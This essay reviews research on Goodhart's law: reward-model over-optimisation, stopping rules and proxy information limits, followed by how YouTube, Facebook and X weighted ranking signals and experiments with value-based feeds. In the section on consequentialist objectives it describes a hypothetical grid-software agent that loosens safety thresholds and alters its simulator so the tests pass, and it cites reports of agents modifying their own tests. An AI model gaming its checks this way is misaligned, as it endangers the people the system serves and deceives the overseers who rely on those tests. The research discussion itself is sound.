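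Real feeds may not be like that. Users who become miserable enough can leave, which roughly limits their losses. This limit doesn't protect people who never open the app but live with its effects on politics or on their neighbours.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Measuring over-optimisation in chatbots is expensive because researchers need many fresh human judgements at each stage. In 2022 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, treated the scores of one reward model as the truth in place of human judgements. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the large model.

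They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they retrain the language model itself. With d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance from the starting model, the true score R followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

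Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the gains fade. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the selected answers are no better than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Regressional noise that follows a bell curve cannot explain the fall in the true score, because with such noise the true score always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

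Larger proxy models and more comparisons led to higher true scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation against the proxy than a smaller one, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model only had the same effect as stopping sooner. It did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

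Human raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. The experiment leaves out this error because it treated the large model's scores as correct by definition. A real chatbot can over-optimise for such answers as well as in the way the experiment measured.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

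Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

best achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance the developer permits. When K is small, it limits the gain. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the amount of data limits the gain, and permitting more distance only risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gains. A plain logarithm did nearly as well, and slightly better in a few tests, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the square root. If the gain followed the formula exactly,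 going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41%.

### The geometry of the turning point

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy harder reduces the true reward in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, made one the true reward, and blended the two to create proxies of varying accuracy. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. In the rest, optimising the proxy fully gave at least as much true reward as optimising it less. The percentage is a poor guide to feeds, because their proxies are not chosen at random, but the experiments show that a bad proxy does not always cause a fall.

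To explain the pattern, Karwowski and colleagues represent each policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each policy is then a point in space, and the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

A walker in a room wants to get as far east as possible but follows a compass that points 60° north of east. In the open, each step takes her partly east. Then she reaches a wall that runs from south-east to north-west. She can still make progress by the compass if she slides north-west along the wall, but each step now takes her further west. The compass still points the same way, but the wall blocks every direction that would make progress both by the compass and towards the east. The feed in the table above reaches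 the equivalent of the wall at (5, 5, 5, 5), where it has used the whole budget of 100.

A walker who doesn't know the true direction can still stop in time if she knows how wrong her compass might be. Call the largest possible error θ. A step at an angle of more than 90° − θ to the compass might lead away from the goal. Such a step also makes slow progress by the compass, and that is something she can measure. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop the optimisation when

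proxy gained per unit of distance < sin θ × (the proxy's gain per unit in its own direction)

With θ = 60°, the cut-off is 0.87. Sliding along the wall yields about 0.26, which is below the cut-off, so the walker stops as soon as she reaches the wall.

This rule prevented a fall in all their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss arises because the rule stops optimisation as soon as continuing might reduce any objective within θ of the proxy. If the walker's real goal had been due north, for example, sliding along the wall would have helped her. The guarantee also no longer holds if the true error is larger than θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the error from expert judgements, which would be much harder for a feed with many kinds of users than for a small grid.

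### How much a proxy must contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable system can optimise it safely. They consider fixed objectives that score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. They liken this to recent reports of AI agents modifying the tests used to score them. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such adversarial behaviour, and warned that their curves might not hold for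 stronger models.

The theory compares two baselines. A policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of people's wishes is useless but mostly harmless: an untrained robot falls over and stays there. A highly capable system with an arbitrary objective is dangerous, because it can bring about extreme outcomes and most of those are bad. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold, V†, set between these baselines. They prove that a capable system can stay above the threshold only if

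bits of information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, q)

Here q is roughly the value that comes from optimising an arbitrary objective. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and q, and it grows as q approaches zero. Each outcome has some average chance that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. Dividing by p matters because the designer does not know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so the proxy must identify many fallback outcomes.

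Suppose, for illustration, that V† = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this takes at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues have far larger quantities in mind, suggesting that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of fallbacks.

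The strength of the conclusion depends on how well preferences generalise. The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is plainly untrue of people. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. They argue that the requirement is still enormous, but this assumes that the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That seems doubtful for broad groups. For example, some feed with few insults is nearly always possible, even if any particular one is not, so p for that group would be close to 1.

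The theorem is also a loose fit for feeds, because a feed can only select existing posts and engineers often change its weights. It applies more directly to an autonomous agent that pursues one unchanging objective.

Marklund and colleagues pair this result with a more hopeful one, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Take the harmless policies as a starting point, and choose a new policy that maximises

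λ × expected proxy reward − KL distance from the harmless policies

The number λ sets the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that budget, optimised at some value of λ, will beat the harmless policies, as long as those policies are not all equally good. A crude proxy can therefore be useful if the system optimises it gently. The theorem guarantees that a suitable λ exists, but it doesn't show how to find it or how large the gain will be.

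### When a proxy stays good enough

Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and others showing that, except in trivial cases, increasing a proxy can reduce the true reward unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Any other useful proxy can be safe to optimise only over a limited range.

Whether optimising a proxy harder makes things worse depends partly on how the proxy's largest errors behave. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error. It finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. The effect can be strong if very large errors are more common, as when a rumour or a public quarrel attracts a huge number of clicks for reasons unrelated to its value. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure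 and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring items.

That is a problem for a feed, which mostly shows people high-scoring items. Clicks could track satisfaction well across all the posts on a platform but poorly among the top-ranked ones. Choosing from fewer candidates would reduce the optimisation pressure, but only slowly. Choosing one item from 60,000 corresponds to a KL distance of about 10 under the formula for best-of-n sampling, and choosing one from 1,000 still corresponds to about 5.9.

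Leaving a good out of the proxy matters less when something else protects it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that over-optimisation does not occur in their model if the system holds every omitted attribute constant and the proxy values the others correctly. A rule against harassment gives a feed a little of this protection, because a post that moderators have removed stays out of the feed however many replies the system predicts for it. But designers can write such rules only for harms they have thought of, and nobody has listed all the omitted attributes.

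Testing helps locate the turning point, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that an algorithm can change its environment, so tests may miss a strong Goodhart effect that appears only after deployment. For example, a two-week trial of a new ranking formula mostly measures how users respond to posts that creators made for the old formula.

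## What happened when platforms changed what they optimise?

YouTube, Facebook and X have each changed their ranking formulas in ways that outsiders can partly follow. The companies announce some changes and publish selected results. Leaked documents, mostly from Facebook, show what employees measured and worried about, usually in fragments. Outside researchers can record what users see, but they rarely know which change to the formula caused it. Cunningham and colleagues gathered much of the evidence from companies and leaks after their workshop.

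### YouTube: clicks, watch time and surveys

YouTube used to rank videos for clicks. Viewers click before seeing any of the video, so a creator could do well with a misleading title. In 2012 the company began to optimise a combination of clicks and watch time. By its own account, clicks fell at first, but in the long run more users kept coming back.

Ranking videos by watch time demotes those that people abandon after ten seconds, but it still rewards padding and content that people struggle to stop watching. YouTube also asks some viewers what they thought of particular videos. A 2018 version of the survey offered the answers "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five answers are positive because people given an ordinary five-point scale mostly choose four or five, which makes it hard for a platform to identify what they liked most.

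### How a survey answer becomes a ranking signal

Survey answers are scarce, so platforms predict them. They ask a small random sample of users the survey question about posts they have seen, then train a model to predict the answers from data on the post, the user and past engagement. The model can then estimate an answer for any user and post, and the platform adds that estimate to the weighted sum with its own weight.

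Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used such surveys. Random sampling gives surveys an advantage over engagement, because a small share of users produces most likes and replies, and those users can coordinate. Platforms can also use surveys to ask about what a like leaves unclear. Someone who likes a picture of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

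A predicted survey answer is still a proxy, and often a loose one. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. If the relationship is linear, posts whose predictions are two standard deviations above average get real answers only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Passing moods probably explain some of that gap, and a small improvement per post could add up over thousands of posts. Systematic errors are more worrying. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects and users than for others. If the model relies on engagement data, creators who provoke replies may also raise their predicted survey scores.

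Survey answers also depend on whether people are asked "Do you like this post?" or "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because the answers correlated with its own measures of misinformation. If so, the survey partly reflected the staff's view of quality. Facebook also tested a "worth your time" question for 15 days in 2020. When it used predicted answers to rank political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to a leaked document. This doesn't show that people found their time better spent.

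### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a thumbs-up, so predicted angry reactions strongly boosted a post's ranking. *Choosing the Right Weights* cites internal evidence that the high weight on anger led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

In 2018 Facebook changed its weights again when it adopted a new objective called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Many users would endorse the goal that name describes, but the formula could only count signs of interaction, such as comments and shares, and people comment on posts that infuriate them as well as on their friends' news.

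Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, soon warned that the change was helping divisive posts to spread and so encouraging people to make them. A leaked Facebook document described research in the European Union in which political parties said the change had forced them to be more negative, which had led them towards more extreme policies. Parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own tone. But if they were right, ordinary experiments comparing feeds would have missed much of the effect, because angrier posts reach users of every feed.

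Facebook's experiments found that the new ranking had very little effect on users' satisfaction or well-being. In a 2018 test, it raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Later measurements with large samples found barely significant or non-significant changes in users' satisfaction with the feed and in whether it showed people who mattered to them. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a comparison group who had gone six months without it.

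In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. This corrected the ranking only for politics, the subject on which engagement ranking and users' stated preferences mostly conflicted in the 2023 Twitter audit. Facebook has since let people describe in their own words what they want to see, but Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) still lists likes, comments and viewing among thousands of signals the feed uses to infer their interests.

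### X publishes its weights

Twitter released part of its ranking code in March 2023. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* lists two of the weights from that period as about −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing thought the code was genuine but heavily redacted and incomplete. The Knight First Amendment Institute observed that the company soon changed the published weights.

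X's January 2026 release covered a new system built around a single large prediction model, and the company's owner, Elon Musk, promised monthly updates, PPC Land reported. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* pointed out that the release lacked the training data and the final model, so outsiders could not tell how the feed would treat a given post. On 13 August X went much further and added the weights it uses in practice. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists them:

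| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Click "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X clarified the next day that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a post has a 1% chance of a like and a 0.001% chance of a report, the like adds 0.005 to its score and the report subtracts about 0.002. A rare signal needs a large weight to have much effect, so the weights alone don't show how important X considers each action.

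X has also tried to make its signals harder to game. According to comments in its code, a negative action affects ranking only if the post reached the person in the home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should have little effect. X still withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, because spammers could use them, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

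The weights have since changed again. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user, reads a release from late November or early December 2026 as setting "Not interested" at −55.72 and a like at 0.708. Multiplying every weight in a weighted sum by the same number doesn't change the order of posts, so only the ratios matter. Mick describes the new penalty as harsher. It did grow relative to a copied link, whose weight stayed at 20, but it shrank relative to a like, from about 86 to 1 in August to 79 to 1 in the later release.

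Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. A post with the reply label is supposed to get no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that X had switched this on. The design addresses the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, since X first rewarded replies and then had to build a system to recognise when creators had provoked them.

Musk has meanwhile announced models that better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read to the end. This resembles YouTube's move in 2012 and has the same weakness. A provocative claim can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out. X has not disclosed how much influence the new models will have.

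Published weights do not show how a feed affects its readers. Gauthier, Hodler and others studied nearly 5,000 X users (*Nature*, 2026). According to Nature Asia, switching on the algorithmic feed may have made users' political opinions more conservative, and the shift remained after they returned to a chronological feed. The algorithmic feed showed more conservative and activist posts and ranked traditional news outlets lower. These results do not tie the shift to any particular weight, but they suggest caution about experiments that remove the algorithm and find no change in attitudes, since its earlier effects may persist.

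### Two ways to choose the weights

Platforms usually set weights through a mix of experiments, surveys and judgement. The workshop participants' rule of thumb was that actions that take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment or saving a post, predict whether a user will return better than quick actions do. X's high weight on copying a link fits that rule, though the weight may also be high because users rarely copy links.

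In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues tried to learn the weights from data instead. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation, and estimated the probability of a yes from everything the user did. To connect behaviour to value, they needed one action whose meaning they were willing to assume. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. It follows that

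P(not valued | behaviour) = P(press | behaviour) / P(press | behaviour, not valued)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users press the button on 2% of the notifications they open but don't value. If they press it on 1% of all the notifications they open, they don't value half of them. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications they open and reply to, they don't value 10% of those, so a notification they reply to has a 90% chance of being one they value.

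Nobody can observe the 2% directly. Milli and colleagues estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They made the crude assumptions that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. With three days of data, the method estimated a 65% probability that a user valued a notification after clicking on it, 77% after watching a video and 93% after replying. It could also account for combinations of actions, which a weighted sum of separate actions misses. For example, a long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had come in through the notification, but weaker evidence if they were already using the app.

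An earlier version of the model had implied that most actions, including clicks, were signs that users did not value a notification. This was because people tend to open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. Once the researchers allowed for this, the ranking of behaviours looked sensible. But their main test of the model was whether its results looked sensible, and they had already used that test to revise it. Comparing the estimates with survey answers, as they suggest, would be a better check.

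The button also limits what the method can detect. The man who watches forty minutes of quarrels after a late shift may never press "See less often", and the model could then count his viewing as evidence of value. Still, negative feedback seems useful. According to leaked Facebook documents from 2022, there was about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones, yet a model that used people's closing of posts to predict dislikes raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

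*Choosing the Right Weights* works from the other direction and asks what the best weights would be if a designer already knew the properties of each signal. Faithfulness is how much more often users perform an action on a better post than on a worse one. Noise is the variance of the platform's prediction of that action. If creators don't game the system, the best weights for the user are in the proportions

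weight ∝ faithfulness / variance

A signal that is three times as faithful as a click to what users value, but six times as noisy to predict, should therefore get half the click's weight. This is a reason not to rely entirely on surveys or explicit ratings, even if they are the most faithful signals a platform has.

In the model, two creators compete for first place, and each puts more effort into provoking an action when that action has a high weight and is easy to provoke. Their efforts end up equal and cancel out, so the user sees the better post as often as before, but both creators have wasted work. The weights that are best for creators therefore favour signals that are hard to manipulate, though the weights that are best for users don't necessarily do so.

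That result assumes that a post's true value stays fixed whatever its creator does to attract engagement, but the European parties claimed that they did change what they said. If chasing comments makes posts worse, users have as much reason as creators to want signals that resist gaming. The evidence on noise is better. Using data on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, the researchers found that weights which allowed for noise gave users more value than weights which ignored it. Allowing for noise also reduced misinformation and favoured better-quality websites, although neither was part of the objective.

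### What less engagement costs a company

The clearest estimates come from platforms that gave some users a mostly chronological feed. In a 2018 Facebook test, those users spent 3% less time on the platform after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. In longer tests by Meta in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a later analysis found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

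A company funded by advertising would be reluctant to give up a fifth of its users' time. But these figures measure the effect of abandoning personalised ranking, which is a much bigger step than changing its objective. They also leave out the effect on creators and friends, who might post less if fewer people responded. The chronological feeds did not clearly give people better material, either. In the 2020 tests, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the usual ranking also contained terms that demoted such sources.

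Smaller changes have reduced engagement far less. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse by removing many of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

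Managers can misjudge changes like these if they measure the results too soon. YouTube's change would have looked like a loss in a launch experiment of a week or two, and a team with a one-year target might never see Facebook's two-year result.

### Does keeping users mean satisfying them?

Defenders of the platforms can argue from those two cases that a patient enough company will serve its users out of self-interest, because companies care most about retention (whether people keep coming back) and people who feel cheated by clickbait eventually leave. In support of this view, several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their predicted survey answers was correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues wrote in their workshop report that they knew of no clear public evidence.

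People also return to platforms out of habit or because their friends are there. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of the active choice to use a platform, but someone who opens an app by reflex in every lift and queue looks the same in the data as someone who opens it because it is useful. A teenager whose whole class makes its plans on Instagram will come back even if she dislikes the feed. Dissatisfaction lowers retention only when it drives people away, and habit and friends can keep a dissatisfied person on a platform for years.

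In these experiments, ranking changes seldom move broad measures of well-being or attitudes by more than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, even when they visibly change how much people use the platform. Slower or wider effects remain possible, but a rise in retention is poor evidence that people's lives have improved. None of the studies measured habit and satisfaction separately, so it is unclear whether retention rewards them equally.

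Some platforms ask people about their last session when they next open the app. One platform at the workshop recommended these surveys as a middle option between ratings of single posts and questions about life in general. The surveys could distinguish habit from satisfaction better than retention can, because they could identify people who keep coming back but keep saying that their last visit was not worth it. A company that found many such people would have to decide whether to make a change that might lead them to visit less.

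## Can a feed be ranked by the values its users state?

Platforms' surveys collect stated preferences, such as whether a post was worth someone's time, but rarely ask about values such as caring, achievement or tradition. Milli and colleagues needed a separate judgement of every post to simulate a timeline from Twitter users' answers. Values are more general, so a person could state them once and a system could apply them to posts that nobody has rated. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a feed in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* and tested whether people could recognise their own values in it.

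### Nineteen values in a circle

The list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory researchers have tested in many populations. For Schwartz, a value is a broad standard of good and bad that applies across situations. Someone who prizes honesty prizes it among friends, colleagues and strangers. The latest version of the theory has 19 values in four groups, listed here under the simplified names that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed to users:

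| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation |
| Openness to change | Independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. This structure was the main reason for choosing his theory over longer lists of values. A feed can move some posts up only by moving others down, and the circle suggests which values are likely to conflict in the ranking.

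### How the sliders rank posts

GPT-4o, a language model, gives each post a score from 0 to 6 for every value, using the text, images and links. A 6 means that the post strongly expresses the value. A 0 means that the post either doesn't express it or contradicts it. The user has a slider for each value, which runs from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more) in steps of 0.25. The system then computes

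score = (slider for caring × caring in the post) + (slider for tradition × tradition in the post) + …

over all 19 values and puts the highest totals first. This is the same kind of weighted sum that platforms already use, with values in place of predicted clicks and replies. If two posts tie, they stay in the order X gave them.

One of the posts that GPT-4o scored comes from someone who became a vice-president at Amazon and promises to explain how readers can win promotion too. Suppose that two invented users, Nadia and Tom, set their sliders as follows and leave the rest at 0:

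| Value | Post's score | Nadia's slider | Adds for Nadia | Tom's slider | Adds for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 6 | 1 | 6 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Independent actions | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Power | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Humility | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Caring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 8.5 | | −5 |

Another post announces a White House initiative on women's health research. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues scored it by hand as an example for the model, giving it 4 for caring and 0 for the other four values in the table. It therefore scores 0 with Nadia's sliders and 4 with Tom's, so it ranks below the promotion advice in Nadia's feed and above it in Tom's.

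The scale gives 0 both to posts that contradict a value and to posts that have nothing to do with it. A post sneering at charity workers would therefore not be penalised in Tom's feed for being uncaring, and would tie with a football result unless it scored on one of his other values.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against human ratings of about 4,500 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single person's ratings differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model is about as reliable as one more rater, but the raters disagreed a good deal, especially about caring. A model that matches the average rater can therefore still misjudge what a particular user sees in a post. Some scores also look strange. For example, GPT-4o scored a post that accused a famous athlete of doping as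 2 for respect, which the system defines as avoiding upsetting or harming other people.

### Can people recognise their own values?

In March 2025, 141 Americans installed a browser extension that collected posts from their own "For You" feeds on X. They completed a 57-item questionnaire that measures how highly a person prioritises each of Schwartz's values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, each showing 20 posts from the same pool of about 270. One feed kept X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value that the participant had rated highly. Each participant had to say which feed contained more content reflecting that value.

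Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Each person had four trials, each with a different value, and 37% of participants got all four right. About 6% would do so by guessing.

Some values were much easier to recognise than others. People recognised a feed ranked by caring in 90% of trials, but one ranked by independent actions in only 62%. They recognised one ranked by respect in 47%, no better than chance, though there were only 17 trials for that value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some of Schwartz's concepts are hard to explain to newcomers. They also suggest that X's ranking may already favour values such as novelty and independence, so ranking by them changes the feed less.

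Most people care about more than one value at a time, so a second experiment in July 2025 let 250 participants set the sliders and watch their feeds change. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues randomly assigned each person a limit of one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. Participants then saw fresh posts and tried to pick out the feed that used their settings. Those who had moved one slider succeeded in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. Within the second group, moving more sliders did not lower the rate significantly.

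Participants recognised their feed less often than they answered correctly, because a guess is right half the time. If they either recognised their feed or guessed, 61.5% correct means they recognised it in about 23% of trials. For one slider, the figure is 45%.

The system may be following the user's settings exactly even when the rate is low. With several sliders set, posts can reach the top for different reasons, so the feed has no single theme to notice. But a user who can't tell whether the system is following their settings will struggle to correct it when it isn't.

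### From a questionnaire to a slider

If people set the sliders by their general values, the settings should match their questionnaire answers. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between the two was 0.39. It was positive for nearly everyone, but a correlation of that size leaves about 85% of the variation in a person's slider settings unexplained.

Separate interviews with 13 people, who talked through their choices as they made them, help explain the gap. One cared about protecting nature but turned that slider down because she expected X to show her the worst of the argument about it. Others were thinking of particular subjects, including one who raised achievement hoping to see more posts about AI. A person's values in life are evidence of what she wants in a feed, but what she wants also depends on what people post there and what she uses the app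 for.

The order of posts in the feeds these 47 people designed was almost unrelated to the order in X's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two orders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of posts, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.06, which means that, if there were no ties, the two feeds agreed on about 53% of pairs.

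Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The number is too weak to establish this, because every post in the comparison had already ranked high enough on X to reach the user's feed. Differences in engagement score among those posts may have little to do with the user's values, even if X's ranking had favoured posts the user would endorse. In a smaller check with 69 people, those with all 19 sliders recognised their feed 69% of the time when the alternative was a random shuffle, compared with 61% for participants in the main experiment, where the alternative was X's order. One explanation Jahanbakhsh and colleagues offer is that X's ranking already reflects a little of what users value.

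Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in participants' engagement feeds, and values with a personal focus were well over twice as prominent as those with a social focus. The feeds that participants designed contained considerably more self-transcendence and openness to change, but only slightly more conservation and self-enhancement. Openness to change includes novelty, so participants were not simply replacing fun with virtue. It's unclear how much of the imbalance in the engagement feeds comes from X's ranking, because users may post more about pleasure than about equality, and the experiment had no chronological feed for comparison.

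### Is a recognisable feed a better one?

Participants had to identify the value-ranked feed, but recognising it doesn't show that they preferred it or would be better off with it. They also used the system for only one session. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say that only a longer study could show whether people would choose such a feed over an engagement feed, and how it would affect them.

A post may express a reader's values without doing her any good. The researchers gave the highest possible score for caring to a post from a war zone about the death of a child who had carried a white flag. Somebody who values caring may feel that she ought to see it, but twenty such posts in a row might leave her too distressed to care for anyone.

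The scores are also a new proxy, and creators would have reasons to game it. If many users gave more weight to caring, a company selling vitamins could fill its posts with concern for tired mothers. GPT-4o scores the values a post expresses and has no way to check whether the author is sincere.

The sliders also didn't replace engagement ranking, because they only reordered a few hundred posts that X had already selected from a far larger stock. If none of those posts expressed tradition, turning up the tradition slider did nothing. A platform could use values earlier, when it chooses candidate posts, and would then have many more to draw on. But Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect companies to add values alongside engagement because engagement is profitable, and they acknowledge that platforms often decide what to launch based on engagement.

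They also concede that a weighted sum misses preferences for combinations of values. Someone who wants posts about societal security only when they are political and also show care can't express that with 19 independent sliders.

### Asking for topics instead

The feed controls that Meta released on Instagram, Threads and Facebook in 2025 and 2026 let users specify topics rather than values. Topics are easier to state and to check. A person who asks for more cycling can see at once whether bicycles turn up. But a friend's photographs of a ride through the Alps and a stranger's complaint that cyclists should pay road tax are both about cycling. A topic control cannot favour the photographs unless it also accounts for how a post treats its subject.

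Values are an imprecise way to find posts on a particular topic. The man who raised the achievement slider to find posts about AI also got posts about a motivational speaker. He was pleased, because he liked the speaker, and he came to see the sliders as a way to find things he hadn't thought to ask for. Another participant hoped the sliders would show her people she disagreed with politically without picking the most monstrous examples, which a topic filter for politics could not do.

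Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting people describe what they want in ordinary language, which could combine a subject with a value. "Political posts by people who are trying to solve something" is a clearer request than any arrangement of sliders. It also leaves more to the system's interpretation, and users may find it even harder to tell whether that interpretation matches what they meant.

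Such controls help only the people who use them, and everyone else gets the platform's default settings. The slider experiments don't show how many people would choose to use them, because participants were paid and had to move at least one slider to continue. Some participants who were given all 19 sliders found the choice overwhelming.

### Building a value into the default

A platform could instead build a value into everyone's ranking. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, aiming to reduce partisan animosity, meaning negative thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards the other political party. They used a political science measure of eight attitudes, including animosity itself, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and distrust of people in general. Two researchers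 rated each of 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on how strongly the post would promote each attitude. Each post's eight ratings added up to a total between 8 and 24.

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to one of seven groups. Six groups each read a mock feed of 60 posts, and the seventh saw no feed. The engagement feed put the posts with the most interactions first. Everyone then rated the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much lower animosity was in each group than in the engagement feed group, and the last column gives the difference in standard deviations.

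| Feed | Points lower | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | 3.2 (not significant) | 0.18 |
| Equal mix of liberal and conservative sources | 1.0 (not significant) | 0.06 |
| Chronological | 4.8 | 0.23 |
| No feed | 8.1 | 0.40 |

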